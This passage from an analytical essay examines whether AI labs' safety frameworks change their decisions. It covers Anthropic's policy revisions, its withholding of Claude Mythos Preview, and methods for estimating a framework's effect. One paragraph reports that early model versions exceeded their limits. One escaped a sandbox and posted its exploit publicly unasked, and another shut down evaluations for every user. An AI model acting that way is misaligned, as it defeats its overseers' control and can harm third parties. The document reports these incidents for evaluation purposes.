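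The determination fits Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was sure any existing model met it, which would have been much harder if the declaration had triggered a pause. But securities law gives companies a strong reason not to mislead investors about their risks, so the share sale may explain Anthropic's candour better than the new policy does.

Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold doesn't by itself stop training or release. The policy instead calls for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, and for outside review if a Risk Report covering such a model has significant redactions. Anthropic had expected to finish most of its Roadmap by the time a model reached the threshold, which it thought might happen as early as the beginning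 of 2027. It had completed the red-teaming and security projects, but the central record of its AI development wasn't due until January 1, and it had retired the alignment goal.

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It moved the start of its next frontier model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to projects that included alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), chief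 executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

The policy didn't clearly require any of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented Anthropic's new measures as voluntary first steps toward legislation he was proposing. He said the delay wasn't a response to a particular incident. Anthropic also faced growing criticism from people concerned about AI safety, and its shares rose on news of the delay (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

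The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down even when it isn't required to. The determination may have contributed, since it would have been awkward to announce that AI progress was about to accelerate dramatically and then start the next training run on schedule. But Anthropic chose a delay of at least six weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought meeting the old requirements might have taken years.

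## The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after Anthropic dropped the duty to pause, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on April 7, gives the main reason as the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had credited the policy when it explained its biological filters, so it had little reason to falsely deny the policy's role here.

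### Restricted access and a 24-hour review

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defensive cybersecurity. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for access.

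Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also tested whether it could turn flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so success didn't mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

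Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Anthropic monitored the partners' use with probes similar to those in its biological filters. It didn't block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do what attackers do, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. For models on general release, it planned to block clearly malicious work, such as writing computer worms, and, in most cases, exploit development.

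Anthropic also took a new precaution inside the company. It had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, it kept the first usable version out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen quick assessments. The group replayed a week of real coding requests, for example, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. It found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and wide internal use began on February 24.

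The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later use. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape a sandbox and message the researcher running the evaluation. It did both, and posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. Another early version, told to end one evaluation, shut down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents and admitted it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally. It still planned to repeat the review for later models, with better tests.

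### Why the policy did not require it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force since April 2, had four capability thresholds. None of them concerned cyberattacks.

| Risk | Threshold in the policy? | Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Hard to say whether the model crosses it; risk very low but not negligible with safeguards |
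| New and worse ones | Yes | Not crossed; risk low even with a general release |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Yes | Applies to the model; risk very low but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Cyberattacks | No | A large advance in finding and exploiting flaws; access restricted |

Nothing in the first four rows prevented a general release, provided that Anthropic kept its existing protections. The company had deliberately kept the policy narrow, defining catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It left other dangers to documents such as its Usage Policy, the rules for customers. OpenAI, by contrast, had included cybersecurity in its framework since 2023.

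Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to covering this decision. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, though without a threshold, and mentioned tiered access and phased deployment as measures to consider. Version 3.1 omits this entry, the passage that most closely matched what Anthropic later did.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy stated more clearly that the company could hold a model back even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic made this change after readers commented on version 3.0. It described the change as clarifying a freedom it already had, and a developer can give itself that freedom without a framework.

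### The allegation of late publication

The policy did require Anthropic to publish its analysis of the model's risks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accused the company of publishing it late, citing two rules in version 3.0 of the policy, which applied until April 2.

When Anthropic "publicly deployed" a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, one rule required it to publish a discussion of the new model's risks. Anthropic published this discussion for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The post argues that this earlier access was also a public deployment. Anthropic had cited the rule in the system card when explaining its April 7 analysis, even though only selected organisations were getting the model.

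A commenter objected that "public deployment" most naturally means that members of the public can use a model, and that the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier draft or card. That reading of the phrase is reasonable, but it would let Anthropic give a powerful model to dozens of companies without triggering the rule. Another commenter replied that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want people to hold it to the stronger reading.

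The other rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. If it had made that determination on February 24, the deadline would have been about March 25. But the policy didn't say when Anthropic had to make the determination, and it's unclear whether a risk that was "very low, but higher than for previous models" counted as significant. The post describes the charge that Anthropic broke this rule as uncertain and the first charge as probably right.

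The discussion under the post contains no reply identified as Anthropic's. The company revised these rules in May, and under version 3.4 the 30 days still start from Anthropic's own determination, which has no deadline. The author doubts that the delay itself mattered much for safety, but worries that a company unable to follow a simple checklist will also struggle with harder judgments.

### Did the framework fail, or did it work indirectly?

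On one reading, the framework failed to govern the most important release decision of its period. Anthropic had spent two and a half years developing rules for dangerous models, but those rules did not cover the danger that led it to withhold Mythos Preview. The decision depended entirely on the judgment of the company's leaders, who could have sold the model to everyone without breaking the policy's capability rules.

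On the other reading, the decision relied on habits that the policy had created. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were used to testing models for dangerous abilities before release, writing down their conclusions and accepting that a bad result might delay a launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer approved major deployment decisions. Because of its biological threshold, Anthropic had also built classifiers and a vetting process for trusted users, and it could adapt both to cybersecurity.

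The technical part of this argument is fairly strong, since Anthropic compares its cyber probes to the biological ones. But the argument better explains how Anthropic could monitor its partners than why it kept everyone else out. If anything, good filters make it easier to release a dangerous model. The policy's largest effect on Mythos-class models may therefore have been to let Anthropic sell them sooner.

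The argument about habits is weaker. OpenAI had security experts test GPT-4 for cyber abilities before any developer had a framework, and a model that finds thousands of flaws in widely used software is hard to overlook. The policy also did not call for the 24-hour review. It treated sabotage from inside an AI company as a serious risk, which may have encouraged the review, but it called for reporting on that risk rather than delaying internal use.

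The review is also an example of a practice that was codified after it began. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the review process before internal deployment. Under the policy, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep following that description or report noteworthy changes. Although the policy didn't create the review, it may now make it harder for Anthropic to drop the review without disclosing it.

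Anthropic's internal records from February to April could help settle the matter. They might show who first proposed restricting the model, whether they cited the policy or its procedures, and whether the company had planned a general release until the cyber results came in. Budgets could show whether Anthropic had expanded its cyber testing because of the policy or for other reasons. The habits explanation would look much stronger if the people involved treated this as a case for which the policy lacked a threshold and followed the usual procedure by analogy, but weak if they mainly discussed the danger to the internet and the company's reputation.

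### Commercial and legal motives

Anthropic also had reasons to restrict access that were unrelated to a safety framework. A wave of computer break-ins using Claude would have badly hurt its business and could have led to lawsuits or harsh regulation. The partners included some of the world's largest buyers and sellers of software. Announcing that the model was too dangerous for the public was also good publicity for the model's abilities.

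The restricted release still cost Anthropic the sales it could have made to non-participants. But the $100 million in credits probably cost the company less than $100 million, since credits are valued at the price customers pay rather than the cost of running the model. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Legal obligations may also have influenced the decision. For legal purposes, Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, under which a catastrophe can be a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could meet that threshold much more easily than it could destabilise global systems. The European Union's Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, also requires developers to assess cyber risks. In its footnote, Anthropic ruled out only the Responsible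 Scaling Policy as the source of the decision, but it didn't cite a legal duty, and it presented the restriction as a way to give defenders a head start.

### GPT-2 in 2019

A developer had held back a model before any framework existed. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other researchers had published a replica.

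OpenAI was worried about what people might do with GPT-2, while Anthropic already had working exploits when it withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI could never have taken back GPT-2's weights after publishing them, whereas Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview and could withdraw a partner's access. Some critics dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt. That suspicion is harder to sustain about the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because the model had found flaws in every major operating system.

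Still, GPT-2 is good evidence that a staged release doesn't require a framework. OpenAI had a general principle in its Charter, which predicted that safety concerns would reduce how much it published, but it had no thresholds or required safeguards. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Caution shared by a small group of people could explain both the GPT-2 and Mythos Preview decisions, as well as why Anthropic wrote a framework.

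### The later releases

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it wanted to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. In June, about two months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes the model as designed to block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) calls it a version of Mythos that is blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

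In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with a three-tier access programme. Security professionals can apply for advanced cyber abilities and less blocking, and the original partners move to a tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* also announces wider restrictions, with new measures against using Claude to find better ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

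Outside testing became less consistent over the same period. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had, for the first time, left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing. The policy requires outside review of some Risk Reports, but not government testing of each new model, so this didn't obviously break it. Developers may find it easier to stop a testing practice that their framework doesn't require.

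None of these changes added cyber risk to the policy. Version 3.4, still current in early December, has the same four areas of concern and no threshold for cyberattacks.

Claude Fable 5 therefore has two sets of filters, only one of which is covered by a promise in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has promised to keep its biological protections at least as strong as they were, but it could weaken the cyber filters without changing the policy, although its legal duties might limit how far. Both sets annoy some legitimate customers and cost money to maintain. If Anthropic keeps them equally strong over the next few years, the promise about biology probably has little effect. If it loosens the cyber filters first, without evidence that the danger has fallen, the promise is probably influencing its decisions.

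## Finding out what a developer would have done without its framework

Comparing Claude's biological filters with its cyber filters is one way to estimate what a framework adds. Every such method has to estimate what safeguards a developer would have had without its framework.

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a policy from many similar cases. Only about a dozen AI developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and they differ so much in size, products and attitude to risk that one unusual company can change the average a lot. Their models also became more capable throughout the period. More dangerous models give a developer more reason to add safeguards with or without a framework, so new safeguards would probably have followed a framework published in almost any year.

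Some safeguards did not exist when developers wrote their frameworks. Anthropic promised in 2023 to make its models resist misuse and built its Constitutional Classifiers later, so there was no earlier plan for those filters to compare with the promise. To judge whether the framework made a difference, we would have to know whether Anthropic would have paid for the research that led to the filters without it.

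A developer knows its own plans and can write a framework rule to match work it is about to finish. The safeguard then appears soon after the rule and looks like a result of it. Budgets and internal schedules would show that the work was already planned, but developers keep them secret.

### Before and after adoption

The simplest method is to compare a developer's safeguards before and after it adopts a framework. This can rule out some effects, because a framework can't have created a practice that was in place well before drafting began. But the comparison is poor at showing what the framework did create, since anything else that changed over the same period could also have caused the new safeguards.

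It also needs a clear date of adoption. Anthropic waited nearly 13 months between the first and second versions of its policy, but published five versions between February and July 2026. Work on a safeguard that took six months to build in 2026 could have started under one version and finished several versions later.

### Adopters against non-adopters

A better method is to also measure how much practice changed at developers without frameworks. Economists call this difference-in-differences. For example, researchers could compare the average number of safeguards per company in two groups, before and after one group adopts frameworks.

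| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Non-adopters | 3 | 6 | +3 |

estimated effect = (9 − 4) − (6 − 3) = 2

Looking only at the adopters would give an effect of 5 safeguards, and comparing the two groups only at the end would give 3. The combined method corrects for both the adopters' head start of one safeguard and the three safeguards that non-adopters added. It assumes that, without a framework, the adopters would also have added three.

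This assumption fails if frameworks affect companies that don't have them. Suppose the non-adopters copied one of their three new safeguards from something the adopters had built for their frameworks. Without frameworks, the non-adopters would have added only two. If the adopters would also have added two, their frameworks account for three of their five new safeguards, and the estimate of two is too low.

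Selection can cause the opposite error. Companies that choose to adopt frameworks may already be more careful, and careful companies may add safeguards faster as their models become dangerous. Suppose there is no copying, but the adopters would have added four safeguards even without frameworks. The true effect is then one safeguard, and the estimate is too high. Subtracting the adopters' initial lead doesn't correct this, because that lead would have grown without frameworks.

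Both errors fit into one formula, where *s* is the number of safeguards that non-adopters added because of other companies' frameworks, and *g* is how many more safeguards the adopters would have added than the non-adopters in a world without frameworks:

true effect on adopters = 2 + *s* − *g*

| Spillover (*s*) | Selection (*g*) | True effect on adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
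| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

All five rows fit the same observed counts. In the fourth row, the estimate is right only because the two errors cancel. The formula also leaves out what non-adopters gained by copying, which is a benefit of frameworks even though it makes them look less effective.

Developers without frameworks are not a very good comparison group for the leading developers. The Seoul signatories that had not published frameworks by late 2025 mostly had less capable models than the leaders, and might have had fewer safeguards simply because their models posed less risk.

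### Do treaties constrain states or select willing ones?

Political scientists have argued about selection in a case with much more data. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its treaty, a promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as payments for imports. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF doesn't directly reward it. Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that the promise has force because a government that breaks it loses credibility with investors and traders. She estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories in similar circumstances.

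Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signing. The IMF generally encouraged members to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions.

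Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign together with later behaviour, allowing hidden traits, such as a government's commitment to open markets, to affect both. By this estimate, selection explained 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the standard method had attributed to the treaty. Signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a government lifted them, and made almost no difference after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that are unwilling to comply.

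Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that intends to sign may lift its restrictions early to make sure it can comply, and the improvement before signing is then partly an effect of the treaty. They also found that selection explained little of the gap between the two studies. When they removed the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the 13-point estimate rose only to about 16. Other choices mattered more, especially how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

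They then tried matching each signatory with a country that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and was similar in wealth, trade and other respects. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories they examined. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43. Matching can only balance measured traits, so unmeasured differences in commitment could still explain part of the gap.

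Two careful analyses of the same 3,100 observations produced estimates ranging from almost zero to 24 points. Neither method would work with only a dozen AI developers. Matching, for instance, would require a company much like OpenAI that had never adopted a framework.

The attention to timing does carry over. Anyone studying a framework should check whether the developer changed its practices in the years before publication because it was preparing to publish.

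Simmons also found that governments were more likely to comply when others in their region did, partly because breaking a rule has milder consequences when everyone is breaking it. If AI developers behave similarly, the effect of one company's framework depends on whether its rivals comply with theirs.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

Careless companies also have reasons to join a voluntary programme. The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after accidents such as the one that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and reported their own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. By the time of the main study of the programme's effects, the association had never expelled a member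 for failing to comply.

That study was King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as were firms that polluted more than similar firms. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations members improved more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying the programme had done harm.

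Responsible Care would probably have looked like a success in a study that only compared members before and after, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing the two groups would understate its benefits, as in the example with copied safeguards. The data can't show whether this happened.

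A later paper, *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), names three general problems with such programmes. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, members may relax once they have joined, and firms may leave others to pay for protecting the industry's reputation. An AI developer with a poor safety record could similarly publish a framework to hide that record. Without the framework, it might have added fewer safeguards than the non-adopters, which would make *g* negative and the estimate of 2 too low. So it isn't safe to assume that selection always makes frameworks look more effective than they are.

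King and Lenox also measured pollution rather than practices. Every member had to adopt the codes, so counting adopted codes would have made them all look good. Counting an AI developer's safeguards has much the same weakness. The hours skilled attackers need to break a filter would be a better measure than whether the developer has one.

King and Lenox could do this because facilities had been reporting their emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no comparable record of safeguards from before September 2023.

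Responsible Care did change afterwards. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the findings by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. King has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the case suggests that outside measurement can help improve a voluntary programme as well as judge it.

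### Comparisons within one company

Researchers can compare two decisions by the same developer instead of looking for a similar company. For example, they can compare a developer's safeguards on either side of a capability threshold. Anthropic put its new filters on Claude Opus 4 but not on Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra once it thought the model might have reached the Critical threshold. In both cases, safeguards changed along with the developer's judgment about its threshold.

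This is decent evidence that the developer used its rule, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without one, because a sensible company sets a threshold near the point where it would start to worry anyway. The developer also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can prepare for the crossing months ahead. Only a few crossings have happened, and each was different.

A second version compares risks that a framework covers with risks that it omits, such as by comparing Claude's biological filters with its cyber filters. The company's general attitude to safety can't explain a difference between them, but the two risks differ in other ways, such as how many paying customers the filters inconvenience. Safeguards also spread from one risk to another, as Anthropic's probes did. If the framework led to the biological probes, it indirectly helped with a risk it doesn't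 cover, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

Researchers could run this test in reverse on OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and took up a similar risk in a separate compliance document in May 2026. If its safeguards against persuasion weakened during those 13 months while its biological safeguards didn't, the framework had probably helped maintain the persuasion safeguards. If nothing changed, including persuasion in the framework may have added little, or staff may have kept up habits that the framework started. OpenAI would have to release test results from before, during and after the gap for others to check whether the safeguards weakened.

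A third approach is to watch what a developer does when a requirement becomes burdensome. If it still complies, that is good evidence that the requirement matters. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is evidence of the opposite, at least for the duty to pause, though that duty may have prompted useful work before then. Outsiders also rarely know how large the burden is, so they can't easily tell whether a company made a sacrifice to comply or found the requirement easy to meet.

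If developers tend to remove the requirements that would have been most burdensome as they repeatedly revise a framework, those that remain will be disproportionately easy to meet. To someone who reads only the current version, the framework can then look like it merely codifies existing practice, even if earlier versions changed that practice a good deal.

### Testimony, court documents and securities filings

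None of these comparisons shows why someone made a decision. People who were involved can explain, as Karnofsky did about Anthropic's filters, but they have interests to protect and may not know what they would have done otherwise. Records from the time are usually better evidence. An email written before a launch with the words "we can't ship this until the filter meets the standard" would be stronger evidence than the same claim made two years later, especially if an earlier email had proposed shipping without the filter.

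Lawsuits can make such emails public, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. But court records are a skewed sample. People sue after something has gone wrong, so the records are more likely to show a framework that people ignored than one that prevented a bad decision. Lawyers also choose which documents to show the judge.

Securities filings have a different bias, because companies have good legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale contains about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A warning that safety commitments could reduce revenue would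 therefore be weak evidence that they had done so.

A figure would be much more useful, such as the sales lost because the policy delayed a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten takeaways from a close reading of the filing, and none is an estimate of what the policy costs or an example of a decision it constrained. One is the judgment that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, the filing is biased in the opposite direction from a blog post for readers worried about AI, where the company has reason to emphasise its sacrifices.

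The filing was also a poor guide to what Anthropic would do next. Mowshowitz took it to mean that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. About a month later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed training its next model. The amended prospectus did disclose that the company had met its research threshold, but under the current policy meeting the threshold doesn't by itself stop anything, so the disclosure doesn't establish a cost either.

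### Why legal requirements blur the comparison

Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have frameworks, which leaves fewer developers without frameworks to study. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California's law has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a new law requires safeguards the adopters already have, and the non-adopters go from 6 to 8 in order to comply. Someone who repeats the calculation after that gets:

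estimated effect = (9 − 4) − (8 − 3) = 0

The frameworks now seem to have had no effect, although the adopters may have had those safeguards for years before the law required them. If legislators copied the requirement from the frameworks, the frameworks also partly caused the non-adopters' two extra safeguards.

A law also changes the comparison for companies that adopted a framework. Without its framework, a company could have done as it liked in 2024, but in 2026 it would still have to satisfy regulators, so the effect of a voluntary policy is now only what it adds to the legal minimum. Companies may start complying before a law takes effect, so that date doesn't cleanly separate the two periods.

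Anthropic keeps two documents, which makes this slightly easier to examine. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as serving California's law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond legal requirements. If something appears only in the voluntary policy, that policy may be the reason Anthropic does it, but Anthropic might do it with neither document. A safeguard that appears in both could also have begun because of the voluntary policy.

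The same laws may eventually provide better data. Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies check their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Evidence that regulators collect from 2026 on could help researchers study later changes to frameworks, but it can't recreate a baseline from 2023.

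### Records that would help

The most basic record would be a dated inventory of safeguards. For each one, the developer would note when work began, when the safeguard started running, which models it covered, what it cost and how well it performed in a standard test. The inventory would also have to include safeguards the developer weakened or removed. Developers could give the sensitive parts, such as limits on outgoing data, to an auditor and publish only dates and categories.

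An inventory doesn't show what a developer was going to do anyway. To record that, the developer could lodge its plans and safety budget with an outside auditor before it starts drafting a framework or a major revision. A year later, the auditor would compare the plans with what happened. It is too late to do this for the first frameworks, but developers revise them often, so there will be more chances. A developer could understate its plans to make the new text look more effective, so the auditor would need to check them against hiring, contracts and computing budgets from the same months.

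The third record would be a log showing which decisions the framework changed. Before checking a proposal against the framework, a team would write down what it wants to do. Afterwards, it would record the final decision, any clause that changed the proposal, and any resulting delay or expense. In the earlier example of the ten safeguards, the log would have contained the manager's proposal to cut the bounty, which outsiders could not see. The log should also include decisions the framework didn't change, since without them it wouldn't show how often the framework changes a decision.

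Even a complete log would miss some effects, because staff who know the rules don't propose things the rules forbid. A well-established policy might therefore produce few entries. The inventory and the lodged plans could reveal some of these effects, for example by showing that a team budgeted for a safeguard nobody had planned before the policy. An outside reviewer could read all three records without making them public. METR reviewed confidential material for Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, though its task was to judge the risk from the models, not how much the policy had reduced it.
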